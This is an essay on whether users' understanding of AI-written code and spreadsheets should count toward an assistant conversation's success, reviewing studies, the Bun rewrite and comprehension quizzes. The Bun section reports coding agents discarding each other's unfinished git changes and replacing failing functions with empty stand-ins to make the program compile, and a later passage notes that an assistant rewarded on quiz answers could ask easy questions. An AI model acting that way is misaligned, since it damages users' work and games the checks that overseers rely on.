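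None of these researchers assigned the habits at random. People who review every change may also be careful in other ways, and might understand more with any tool. Bergh and colleagues saw a similar split among their students. Fifteen mostly pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. They suggest a future experiment that tells students how to use the assistant, which would show whether the habit itself affects understanding.

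### Why users still prefer the agent

The students who used the agent knew they understood their code less well, but they still wanted to use one again. The chatbot group also favoured an agent over the chatbot for new tasks, giving them average ratings of 3.9 and 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the option of switching between the two at 4.1. In written comments, students praised the agent's speed and accuracy, and many said they had hardly needed to think. One student rarely reviewed the changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

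These preferences aren't necessarily a mistake. The students were building a game for course credit and had no reason to think they would need to change it later, so they may have understood it well enough for the use they expected. They might have answered differently if they had been responsible for a shop's accounts. But an assistant trained on satisfaction would learn from the preferences of both kinds of user, and ratings given at the end of a conversation come before most of the problems caused by not understanding the result.

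### How far the findings reach

There is good evidence that a short program made with AI help can pass its checks while its user understands it less well than if they had written it themselves. The size of the loss is much less certain. It was almost nothing on questions about the effect of a change, about 6 points when people could consult all their code, and 23 points when they saw only a piece of it and had to say what that piece was for. The loss also seems to depend on how much of the work people leave to the assistant. Most participants were students, and there were too few professionals to estimate the effect on them reliably.

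The models are also older and weaker than the best ones available in October 2026. Current agents can do much larger tasks with less help, so users may have fewer reasons to look at the code. That could make the loss greater, but users could also need to understand the code less often if agents take over more of the debugging and maintenance. Martin-Lopez and colleagues raise this possibility, but they expect that people will still have to oversee the work and answer for it.

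All of these experiments concern programming. The closest comparable study of writing, by Kosmyna and colleagues, tested how well people remembered their essays, not how well they understood them.

Balepur and colleagues list data analysis among the kinds of work that still need testing, and the results there could well differ. Someone who reads an essay before handing it in has at least seen the whole argument, but someone who sees a plausible total in a spreadsheet may not have seen the formula that produced it. The loss of understanding might therefore be smaller for essays than for code and larger for spreadsheets, but the experiments on code can't settle either point.

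## Whether understanding belongs in the definition of success

People who understand a program less well because an AI helped make it have not necessarily had a bad conversation. Someone who wanted a working script and got one may reasonably say that nothing is missing. The argument for counting comprehension as part of success rests on four premises:

1. A conversation succeeds by what it leaves the user able to do.
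2. A user who must answer for, check or change the artifact needs to understand it.
3. An artifact can pass its checks without the user understanding it.
4. The assistant's conduct affects whether the user understands it.

### Testing the premises

Conversations A and B gave the shop manager the same script, but only the manager in B can decide whether to keep the 1% rule. People who judge a conversation by what the user can do afterwards will rate B higher, while those who judge it by whether it delivered what the user asked for will call both successes. The second group may say the manager in A has a separate problem, just as a dealer who sells a sound car to someone who can't drive has still made a proper sale. Both views are coherent, but a score used for training must rate A and B either the same or differently. Since the difference could cost the manager money, there seems to be little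 reason to leave it out of the score.

The premise needs a limit, because a conversation that also taught the manager to program would leave them able to do more, but it wouldn't be a better response to a request for a script. Only what the user will need to do with the result should count.

Comprehension consists partly of the ability to check and change an artifact, so people who must do either need it almost by definition. For people who must answer for an artifact, the premise holds if they have to give reasons, but not if they only bear the cost. The shop's owner answers for the script in the sense that she pays if it loses money, and she can do that without knowing how it works. The manager who has to tell a customer why a bill still shows as unpaid needs some understanding of the script.

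Many users may be in that position. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, by how much was at stake. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved work that affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could do serious damage, and 20% involved private, fully reversible work. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the labels describe what an error could do, not who would have to explain or repair the result, and the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on only ten conversations for each attribute.

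The experiments on code support the claim that an artifact can pass its checks while its user understands it poorly, although the loss of understanding was sometimes small. The claim fails for artifacts that a person can understand at a glance, such as a four-line party invitation.

The evidence is weakest on whether the assistant's behavior affects how much users understand. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues suggests that the choice of tool does, but the group that understood more had also written more of the code. None of the experiments on code showed that an assistant could deliver the same program and leave its user understanding it better. Some users will also refuse to read anything. Blaming the assistant would then be unfair, but the conversation could still have failed, just as an operation can fail through no fault of the surgeon. An assistant's influence on understanding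 is therefore relevant to whether to train on comprehension, but not to how success is defined.

Since the premises hold only sometimes, they support counting understanding as part of success only to the extent that the user will have to explain, check or change the result.

### Rules that already require an explanation

Some programmers accept AI-written code only if they can explain it. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, wrote *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) in response to the spread of the term "vibe coding". His "golden rule" for production-quality work is that he won't add code to a project if he couldn't explain exactly what it does to somebody else.

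The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined that term a few weeks earlier. He described accepting every change without reading it, pasting error messages back to the model, and letting the code grow "beyond my usual comprehension". He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but other people soon applied the term to all programming with AI. Willison uses it only for building software without reviewing the code, and he is happy for people to do that when a bug couldn't cost anyone money, expose private data or damage a reputation.

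Karpathy has since drawn a similar line. Uxcel, a training site for designers, quotes him as saying of more serious work, "You are still responsible for your software, just as before." According to Aktagon's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), he no longer remembers the names of settings in PyTorch, a library for building AI models, because agents recall them perfectly. But he still understands how the library uses memory and the main decisions about a program's structure. His standard allows a person to leave many details to the agent while still understanding the code at a higher level.

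LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, has a formal policy that contributors may use any AI tool but must read and review what it generates before asking anyone else to. They are accountable for the result and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy advises newcomers to start with changes small enough to understand fully, and strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions of changes, including their reasons and any doubts.

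LLVM's main reason is to save time for its maintainers, who review contributions. If contributors don't understand their own changes, a maintainer has to work them out instead. One of the policy's examples of an acceptable contribution comes with a formal proof from a tool called Alive2. LLVM calls such a proof a strong signal of the change's value and correctness, so a good enough check can apparently replace part of a person's understanding.

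The project behind the programming language Zig is stricter and bans AI-written contributions altogether. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that Zig's maintainers review changes partly to develop contributors they can trust later, and that reviewing even a perfect AI-written change wouldn't help with that. This concern is about people's general skill, not just whether they understand a particular artifact.

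These rules all apply to people who write code that others will rely on. They are good evidence that experienced programmers expect those people to be able to explain their work, but they are little help in deciding what a shop manager should know about a script used in one shop.

### A product, not a lesson

If a manager asks for a script and the assistant responds with explanations and a quiz, it overrides the manager's judgment about how to spend the afternoon and what is worth knowing. *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026) quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who decided after five months that he would rather buy software from companies that manage it professionally. Willison agrees, and says he could learn plumbing from videos but would rather hire a plumber.

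This is a good reason not to make every user sit through a lesson. But the manager in A didn't choose to be ignorant of the 1% rule, because nobody mentioned it. People who buy software from a company can also rely on employees who understand it, whereas there may be nobody who understands the manager's script. The assistant should explain in a sentence how the script treats short payments. If the manager then declines to hear more, the assistant should respect that.

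Some users welcome explanations. In the conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed, users mainly asked for explanations or further detail in 21% of those with the highest stakes, compared with 11% in the category just below. They used the output unchanged in 21% of the conversations with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest. Still, most people with high-stakes work didn't mainly ask for explanations, and those who did may not have understood the answers.

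Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. But if the script sends false reminders, the customers suffer, and they never agreed to the manager's lack of interest in understanding it. The manager can accept a risk to the shop's money, but can't accept this risk on the customers' behalf.

### Things people use without understanding them

People drive cars, take medicines and send money without being able to explain how any of it works. Tavantzis and colleagues point out that developers, too, have always reused code they did not fully understand, and they see AI as changing the scale and speed of this. By May 2026, even Willison was no longer reviewing every line that agents wrote for him, including production code. He compares this to using an image-resizing service built by another team in the same company. He would read its instructions, try it, and look at the code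 only if something went wrong.

The comparison makes him uneasy, because a human team has a reputation to protect and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not. He also worries that each time unreviewed code turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

Cars and medicines have makers who are liable for them, experts who can step in, and years of use by many people, while the invoice script has one user and no history. Willison now thinks that two weeks of daily use is better evidence of a program's quality than its tests and documentation, since an agent can produce impressive versions of both in half an hour. If so, users need to understand an artifact less as its record of use gets longer. But people can use a program without noticing its faults. The script could run for two weeks without anyone discovering the 1% rule if no customer underpaid or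 nobody compared the amounts.

### Better tests

The manager's time might be better spent on tests than on understanding the script. Tests can run every time the script changes. People are less reliable because they get tired and change jobs, and in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues they missed some of the planted errors. When someone can state exactly what a program should do, good tests will often protect the user better than understanding would.

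But someone has to decide whether a test should require the script to accept or reject a payment of 1,985. If the assistant also writes the tests, it may build its own choice into them. Lyu and colleagues found a similar problem among people who build coding agents, whose tests sometimes became the standard of correctness only because they existed. Better tests reduce how much of the code the manager has to understand, but the manager still needs to know which rules the script follows and whether they suit the shop.

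### A colleague who understands

Organisations exist partly so that people don't all have to know the same things, and a manager whose programmer friend knows the script has little reason to study it too. This is a decisive objection to requiring that users always understand the result themselves.

However, teams can no longer count on having such colleagues. The friend would come to understand the script by writing it, but if an assistant writes it, there may be nobody who understands it unless someone makes the effort. An assistant could reasonably ask the manager who will look after the script, and explain more if the answer is nobody.

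### An AI that does the maintenance

Perhaps nobody needs to understand an artifact if an AI can explain, check and change it on request. The best test of this idea is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that people download more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the translation of the whole program from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and whose model Claude Fable 5, then unreleased, did much of the translation.

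The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner wanted to use Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide, then wrote an analysis of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.

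After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One would write some code, two others would look for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth would apply the corrections. Eleven days after the start, the translation passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner added its roughly one million lines to the project. He estimates the work would have taken three engineers who knew Bun well about a year. The AI's work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

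Nobody could read a million lines closely in 11 days, and Sumner doesn't claim he did. He read many of them next to the Zig originals, checked that the reviewing copies of Claude were catching discrepancies, and made sure the tests were actually running. He understood the code mostly at a higher level. He had written the first version of Bun, and he knew how its parts worked together and where memory errors came from.

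Sumner also kept this knowledge useful by having the agents translate the code almost mechanically instead of redesigning it, partly so that his team could still maintain it. As he puts it, "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code." In Naur's terms, the team's theory of the program survived because most of it was still true of the translated code. Sumner broke Willison's rule if it means being able to explain every line before accepting it, but he probably kept it if it means being able to open any file and work out what it does.

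Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is much less impressed in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Kelley has fallen out with Sumner, and he overlooks both the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading when he calls the code unreviewed. But he is right about the tests, because Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults even though every test passed.

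One bug came from a line that both checked a condition and did a necessary job. The line always ran in Zig, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version users receive, so the job was done only in the version developers use. Another bug came from a temporary number the agents had left in the code. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

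Nineteen faults is not many for a program of this size, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. By July, the new version had also fixed 128 bugs found in the old one. That month, Willison found the Rust version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that it was already in wide use. Bun's developers have continued to find problems, as one would expect. Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, though many of these may have had nothing to do with the translation.

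Bun therefore shows that someone can take responsibility for a large program without having read all of it, but not that someone who understood nothing about the program could have done the same. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what others would need to repeat the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on the AI. The shop manager has none of these, nor an older version of the script to compare the new one with.

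The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people make too much of the older version. He believes AI can produce and keep refining very complex software if someone builds a way to verify the software and directs the AI properly. But directing it properly takes some understanding of what the software should do.

AI already does part of Bun's maintenance. An automatic tool feeds the program unusual inputs and sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. Sumner also plans to gradually rewrite the translated code in the style Rust programmers normally use. As the code becomes less like the Zig original, his team's knowledge of that original will help them less, which will make the rewrite a better test of whether a team can leave the understanding to AI.

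### When the AI is missing or makes a mess

A user who depends on an AI for maintenance needs access to one. Kahn (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. The US Commerce Department had barred the company from supplying them to foreign nationals. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. For more than two weeks, the public couldn't use the model that had done much of the work on Bun.

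This outage only modestly supports the view that users should understand their artifacts. Programs that Fable had written kept working, and most users could presumably switch to another model. But a shop that can't send bills until someone repairs its script may not be able to wait two weeks, and someone would have to tell another model what the script is supposed to do.

A model can also change while it remains available. Lyu and colleagues describe updates by AI companies that altered how an agent planned and behaved, even though the team using it had not changed its own code or instructions. If the manager asks an assistant about short payments this month and next, the answers may differ. A manager who knows the 1% rule has some chance of telling which is right.

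Agents can also damage the work they are supposed to maintain. About two minutes into the full translation of Bun, the agents started interfering with one another's files. Some used commands that set aside or discard unfinished changes in git, the program that tracks versions of the code. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, and the work resumed. Later he wanted every part of the program to compile, and Claude took this to mean it could replace functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions again to correct this.

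These mishaps did no lasting harm, so they don't show that an agent can leave users with damage they can't repair. But Sumner could repair the damage because he knew what the git commands did and could tell a working function from an empty one, which the shop manager might have accepted.

As agents improve, relying on them will become more reasonable. If they learn to find and fix faults reliably, few users will need to maintain code, and many won't need to verify it either. Users will still have to say what they want and notice when they aren't getting it.

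### Always, never, or when the user is responsible

The objections leave three positions worth comparing. Understanding could be necessary for success in every conversation, in none, or only when the user will be responsible for the artifact.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to write a birthday party invitation. It is harmless to require that the host read the date and address, but silly to require that they explain why the assistant chose a certain phrase. The host will never have to maintain the invitation, so a pleasant and accurate one is a complete success.

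The host would need to understand more if the assistant made the invitation as a web page that collected guests' phone numbers and allergies. Willison warns that anyone who builds a tool to handle private information needs to know how that information might leave their machine. The host should know where the page stores the guests' information and how to delete it, but can ignore the rest of the code.

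If understanding never counts, conversations A and B about the invoice script are equally successful, even though only the manager in B knows about a policy that affects the shop's income. If understanding always counts, both conversations could fail, provided the rule requires the manager to understand the code. It is more sensible to make the requirement depend on what the manager is responsible for. Conversation A then falls short if the manager has to deal with complaints about nightly reminders, but it may be good enough for a single run that the bookkeeper checks.

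This position is the best of the three, but it can be hard to apply. The assistant may not know who will be responsible, and the user may not know either. A script written to clear a single backlog can easily end up running every night. The assistant can ask what the user plans to do with the script and mention any rule that would matter if those plans changed.

Understanding matters much more when the result is a hospital dosing sheet. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant for a spreadsheet that calculates children's doses of a medicine at 15 milligrams per kilogram. A child who weighs 20 kilograms should get 300 milligrams, but if someone enters the weight in pounds, as 44, the sheet will give 660 milligrams. The formula is correct and would pass any test that used kilograms. The hospital should require a sheet that checks the units or rejects weights that are unlikely for the child's age,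 however well its staff understand it. But the designer may not foresee every mistake, and a nurse who knows how the sheet works might notice that 660 milligrams is too much.

The nurse can't waive this requirement to save time, because the risk falls on the child. Nurses who use the spreadsheet need to know what to enter, roughly what dose to expect and when to stop and ask, but they don't all need to understand its formulas in full. The pharmacist who approves it needs to be able to recalculate doses by hand and explain the spreadsheet's limits. If the nurse in the conversation isn't authorized to approve it, the assistant should say that a pharmacist needs to check it before anyone uses it to treat a patient.

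## Ways to test understanding at the end of a conversation

An assistant can advise a nurse to have a pharmacist approve a spreadsheet, but it can't tell from the conversation whether either of them understands it. Users who say that everything is clear are reporting that they feel they understand. To learn more, someone has to ask them to do something with the result. A comprehension probe is a short test that does this at the end of the conversation.

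Teachers, doctors and programmers already use several formats that could serve as probes. Applied to the invoice script, they might look like this:

| Format | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these column names does the script use? | Memory of the artifact |
| Locating | Which lines decide that an invoice is paid? | Finding the right place, a first step in verifying or maintaining |
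| Purpose | What is this line for? | Explaining |
| Predicting a change | What would happen without this line? | Explaining and maintaining |
| Finding mutations | Which lines contain an error? | Verifying |
| Extension task | Make the script read the new bank's files. | Maintaining |
| Teach-back | Say in your own words how the script decides that an invoice is paid. | Explaining |

Recall is the least useful of these tests, because people who keep an artifact can usually open it. Most of the other tests, as programmers use them, require reading code, so the manager and the bookkeeper would fail them even if they knew the shop's rules well. But a tester can ask about the script's behaviour instead. The bookkeeper could look for a planted error in the list of paid invoices, and the manager could predict what will happen to a particular payment.

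### Questions about Learners' Code

Even before AI assistants, programming students sometimes had working code they didn't understand, because they had copied it or changed it at random until it worked. A teacher can check a student's understanding by asking about the program, but can't do this with hundreds of students. In *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed using software to ask students about specific parts of programs they wrote themselves. They called these Questions about Learners' Code.

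In their design, the software first reads the student's program and lists facts about it, such as the names of its variables. It then runs the program on the teacher's test cases and records what happens, such as how often a loop repeats. Each question template has conditions, so a question about loops goes only to students whose programs contain a loop. The software fills in the template with line numbers and names from the student's program and, where it can, works out the correct answer.

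The templates cover what the text contains, what the program does when it runs, and what each part is for. The questions about purpose were the closest to explaining, but they were also the hardest to automate because most needed open answers, which software in 2021 could rarely mark.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask about purpose in a multiple-choice question. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) did this with 291 engineering students in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*. The students wrote a function that averages rainfall figures, ignores negative numbers and stops when someone enters −999. The software then asked them to pick out the variable names in their program, say from which line it could jump to its error-handling code, and choose the purpose of a given line. The wrong options for purpose included "Ignores negative input" and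 guarding against division by zero. Another line in the program might well do either, so students could not rule these options out just by knowing the assignment. Students had one attempt, and 27% got at least one question wrong.

### Letting a language model write the questions

Language models can write questions about almost any program without relying on templates. Martin-Lopez and colleagues used one because interviewing everyone in their largest session would have taken about four hours. When a participant finished a task, the server saved the code and an experimenter ran a script that sent it to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers prompted the model to act as a computer science lecturer checking whether a student understands the code. The questions could cover all of a new program but only the changed lines of an existing one, so that nobody had to explain code the researchers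 had supplied.

For most tasks, o1 wrote six questions that participants could answer with a line number, such as where the new code computed the total duration of each game. It also wrote three open questions about the program's logic or the reasons for a choice. It was prompted to leave out details such as exact strings, which participants could have searched for. In the two tasks that involved code for testing other programs, the line-number questions were trivial, so o1 wrote six open questions instead. Participants had 20 minutes and could consult their code, but not AI or the web.

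The researchers later discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions because a keyword search could answer them or because they asked why participants had done something the task required. A probe for ordinary users could also leave out the second kind. Asking the manager why the script compares payments with invoices would be pointless, since that was the request. The 1% rule is worth asking about because the assistant added it. Whoever writes the questions should compare the request with the artifact and ask about important decisions the user didn't make.

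Asking only about changed lines can miss such a decision when the work spans several conversations. If the manager returns in the spring to adapt the script to a new bank, the 1% rule won't be among the changes, although the shop still depends on it.

Balepur and colleagues left less of the question writing to their model. All their students built the same game, so the researchers knew that every complete program would have a status message, a centred page and some code to draw the board. They wrote two question templates for each of these, one about its purpose and one about the effect of changing it. GPT-5.2 found the relevant snippet in the student's program and filled in the names. One question was what would happen if the status message got a new identifier but the code that updates it still looked for the old one. The right answer is that the message would never update. If a student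 hadn't attempted a part of the game, the software skipped the questions about it.

The other six questions tested recall. The software sampled names and snippets from the parts that students had to write, and GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong options, including snippets that would do the same job as the student's own. These questions only work if the rest of the code is hidden, as it was in this experiment.

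Templates make it easier to compare users' scores, which is necessary in an experiment. A general assistant can't rely on them in the same way, because one user may want a script and the next a contract or an essay. It would need something closer to the o1 design, although some users would then get harder questions than others.

A compromise is to have people approve the topics and let a model write the questions. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a system that examined 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. For each assignment, the system proposed topics and staff removed about 15%, some because students could have answered from the instructions alone. A topic might name a file, a command in it that starts new processes, and what to ask about, such as whether the code detects when that command fails. An AI examiner then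 read the student's code and wrote a question about a particular line, which the screen highlighted. If it found a flaw in the code, it could ask about that instead.

Each student answered three questions in a typed dialogue of up to 16 minutes, with the code in view. The examiner scored every answer from 1 to 5 and used the score to set the difficulty of the next question. Students got a 3 if they described what the code did but not why, and an answer didn't drop below 4 just because the student forgot a name. One student had written a function that ran whenever the program received a signal but did nothing, and had put the code that printed messages elsewhere. When asked why, the student said this made it possible to track the signals and kept the code tidy. The examiner gave this answer a 3 because it left out the main technical reason, which is that printing from such a function isn't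 safe.

A dialogue can also follow up a vague answer. If the manager says that the script "allows for small differences", the examiner can ask how small. *ProofPaths* (2026) applies the idea to students' written solutions. Its interview agent asks students to justify their steps and bases further questions on their answers. One calculation has a single answer only if no column of the data can be worked out from the others, so the agent follows up by asking about a duplicated column. For a business plan in a spreadsheet, an examiner might similarly ask what happens to the forecast if two customers are really the same company.

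### Planting errors by hand

Oertel and colleagues chose error-finding because it avoids much of the trouble of writing and marking questions. The task is the same for every program, and a participant either finds a mutation or doesn't. The experimenter inserted the mutations by hand, using five kinds of change:

- adding or subtracting one from a whole number
- reversing or altering a condition
- changing an arithmetic operator or the order of a calculation
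- replacing one value from a fixed list, such as a customer type, with another
- altering the order of control, for example by turning an "else if" into an "if"

Every mutated program still had to compile, so participants needed to find errors in what the code did rather than in its syntax. The experimenter tried to plant similar errors in similar solutions. Participants marked the lines they thought were wrong, using only the task description, an example of how to call the program and the altered code. The unseen code had an extra mutation so that participants couldn't stop looking once they had found the expected number of errors.

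In the invoice script, a mutation might make the program skip the last payment in the bank's file. A tester would have to add it to a copy and delete the copy afterwards, because a mutation left in a script that sends reminders could do real harm. Error-finding also can't show whether the user would notice a mistake that was already in the script.

### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back, in which the patient restates medical information in their own words. *Empowering patients through effective communication* (Mahmoodi, 2025) describes it as a respectful check on whether the information got through, not a test of the patient. If the patient has misunderstood, the clinician explains again.

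There is no standard procedure. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, describes a cycle in which the clinician gives new information, asks the patient to repeat it, corrects any mistakes and asks again, as often as necessary. Before the first check, the clinician makes a "framing statement", which presents the exercise as a way to communicate well and may spare the patient embarrassment. *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a pharmacist who explains the dose, the timing and what to do about side effects, then asks the patient to explain it all back. In another version it describes, patients and the relatives who care for them repeat a process step by step, then demonstrate it before leaving hospital. The demonstration tests whether they can carry out the process as well as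 explain it.

*Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* quotes a doctor who told a man with diabetes, already taking glipizide, to add metformin. Three months later the man's blood sugar was still high. He reported no problems with the metformin, but he had stopped taking glipizide because he thought he was supposed to. Asking him to list the medicines he would now take probably would have revealed the misunderstanding. Asking whether the metformin was causing problems could not have, just as asking the manager whether the script looks fine won't reveal the 1% rule.

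Clinicians may not see the need to ask patients what they have understood. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, cites research in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly. An assistant's impression that a user has understood could be just as unreliable.

Teach-back is a suitable test of understanding because the person asking treats a poor answer as a fault in the explanation, and developers would want to improve the assistant's explanations. But people can repeat an explanation without being able to use it. The request can also sound condescending, as the same doctor admits, so an assistant might do better to ask, "How would you describe this to your bookkeeper?"

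### Quizzes before code is merged

Some programmers already take quizzes on code that AI wrote for them. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, and the change joins the project when someone merges it. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, presents a tool called Commit Comprehension Gate. The tool sends the changed lines to Claude, which writes three multiple-choice questions about their logic. It then posts the questions as a comment and blocks the merge until the developer has answered all three correctly. Only the developer who made the change can answer. If the developer changes the code again, Claude writes new questions.

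The author can retry without limit and so can pass by elimination. The tool also keeps the answers in a hidden part of the comment, in an encoding that anyone can reverse in seconds. It should still make a willing developer stop and read, but it wouldn't stop one who only wants to get past it. In July 2025, dkamm announced an earlier tool, PR Quiz, in *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*. PR Quiz lets a team limit the number of attempts and exempt small changes.

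Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, uses quizzes to test whether he understands the code an AI agent writes for him. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) describes having the agent write an explanation of each change it makes, which covers the existing system and the idea behind the change before the code. Each explanation ends with five interactive questions, because it is easy to read an explanation and wrongly believe you understood it. Litt doesn't send code to others until he can pass the quiz, and he follows the same rule when he reviews their code. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because agents can easily work faster than he can understand.

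Litt wants to understand the program mainly so that he can think of what it should do next, which requires knowing how it works now. Verifying is a lesser reason because he expects agents to become better at checking their own work. His quiz is therefore closer to a test of whether he can maintain the program, although multiple-choice questions can test this only indirectly. It also helps that Litt wants to know the answers, which may not be true of a shop manager at the end of a long afternoon.

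### Five questions for the shop manager

A probe for the manager should ask about the script's behaviour and include at least one question that tests whether they know the 1% rule. The following example assumes that the script runs every night and sends reminders for unpaid invoices. Nobody has tried it on real users.

| Question | Model answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How would you tell a new bookkeeper what the script does each night? | It compares the bank's payments with the open invoices, marks the ones that match as paid and sends reminders for the rest. | Explaining |
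| 2. A customer owes 5,000. What is the smallest single payment the script will accept as full payment? | 4,950, because it accepts anything within 1% of the invoice. | Explaining, by prediction |
| 3. A customer with open invoices for 1,990 and 2,000 pays 1,990. The script marks the 2,000 invoice as paid. Is that right, and how could it happen? | No. The customer paid the other invoice exactly, but the payment is within 1% of both. | Verifying |
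| 4. What would happen if the script accepted only exact payments? | Transfers that lost a little to bank charges would stay open, and those customers would get reminders. | Explaining and maintaining |
| 5. The shop is changing banks. What would you ask an assistant to change, what should stay the same, and how would you check the result? | Change how the script reads the bank's file. Keep the matching rule and the reminders. Run it on payments whose correct matches are known and compare the lists before sending anything. | Maintaining |

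Only the second question requires the 1% rule. A manager who doesn't know the rule has no reason to answer anything but 5,000, and is very unlikely to guess 4,950. Asking whether the script accepts slightly short payments would be a much weaker test, because half of those who guess would be right and the question would suggest that such a rule might exist. The explanation in conversation B may have used an invoice for 2,000, so a different amount also tests whether the manager can apply the rule. Someone who believes that the script looks up the bank's charges will probably say that the answer depends on the bank, which exposes the misunderstanding.

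The later questions reveal that the script allows small differences, so the manager shouldn't be able to go back and change the second answer. The third question has two parts because some people, like the bookkeeper, can see that the script closed the wrong invoice but don't know why it did.

A manager who will run the script once, without reminders, might need to answer only the second and third questions. A programmer who takes over the script should have to make the change in the fifth question, not just describe it.

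### Who asks, when, and with what help

A separate model that reads the request and the artifact is a better choice to write the questions than the assistant that made it, even though the assistant has the whole conversation. The assistant may have added the 1% rule without treating it as a decision worth mentioning, and it could then leave the rule out of the questions too. If its reward depended on the answers, it would also have a reason to ask easy questions. For work like the dosing spreadsheet, a pharmacist should decide what the questions must cover, such as units and the largest plausible dose, even if a model writes them.

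The best time to ask is probably after the artifact has passed its checks and before the user relies on it. Lehtinen and colleagues preferred to question students after their programs had passed the tests, partly because research suggests that explaining your work is more useful once you know whether it is right. They also warned that students who have just got a program to work may feel they have done the hard part and resent the questions. Shop managers could easily feel the same.

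Experimenters often don't tell participants that they will be tested. Oertel and colleagues told participants that the research was about code quality and efficiency, so that they wouldn't study the code unusually closely. If an assistant regularly ended conversations with questions, users would soon expect them. That would suit Litt, who wants the quiz to affect how he works, but the scores would no longer measure what people learn when they expect no test. If the assistant corrects wrong answers, as in teach-back, it should record the first answers separately, because only those show what the user understood before the correction.

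Whether to allow AI help during the test depends on what the user will have later. A manager who will always be able to ask an assistant doesn't need to adapt the script alone. But if an assistant answers the second question, the probe doesn't show whether the manager knows the 1% rule. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) tested ChatGPT on program comprehension questions, and users could give it quiz questions too. A sensible arrangement would let users open the artifact and their notes, but not consult an AI, while they explain or verify the artifact. They could use an assistant for maintenance, which would test whether they know what to ask for and can tell whether they got it.

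A ban on using AI during the test is hard to enforce outside a laboratory. Sarne and colleagues examined students in a recorded room, while Commit Comprehension Gate checks only which account posted the answers, so an author can copy them from a chatbot. Users have a reason to cheat when a wrong answer blocks their work. They have much less reason if they get the artifact regardless of their answers and the score is used only to evaluate the assistant, but they may then answer carelessly.

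## Whether the answers measure understanding

A manager who says the script will accept 4,950 for an invoice of 5,000 almost certainly knows the 1% rule. Few questions give such clear evidence of understanding, so anyone who uses a probe has to consider how far to trust its scores. A probe is valid to the extent that its scores reflect the ability the tester cares about, and reliable to the extent that the same person would get a similar score on another day or with other questions of the same kind.

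A probe can be reliable without being valid. Managers who had to recall the script's column names might get the same scores every week, but those scores would be a poor measure of whether they could spot a wrongly matched payment.

### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

Martin-Lopez and colleagues had to discard about one in ten of the questions that o1 wrote for them. For example, one question was where the program converted a price from text to a number, but a comment in the code already labeled that step. One researcher reviewed each question and a second checked the decision. They disagreed about only eight of the 1,170 questions, and dropped any that either found unclear.

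An assistant that quizzed users straight after a conversation would have no such reviewers. At the same rate of faulty questions, about 42% of five-question quizzes would contain at least one, if faults occur independently. A trivial question does limited harm because nearly everyone gets it right, but it takes the place of one that might have shown whether the user understood.

Templates seem to produce fewer mistakes. When Balepur and colleagues checked 40 of their questions about purpose and change, the official answer was right every time. In one question the model had picked out the function that handles a move instead of the one that draws the board, and another 30 questions contained one more such mistake. But this check mostly tested whether the answers were correct. Martin-Lopez and colleagues also judged whether the questions were worth asking, which a correct answer doesn't guarantee.

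Users can also guess. To check whether the wrong options were easy to spot, Balepur and colleagues gave 12 of their recall questions to two students who had never seen the code. The students got 38% right, while guessing would average 50%. With so few answers, the shortfall could easily be due to chance, and the students' scores showed no sign that the options contained useful hints.

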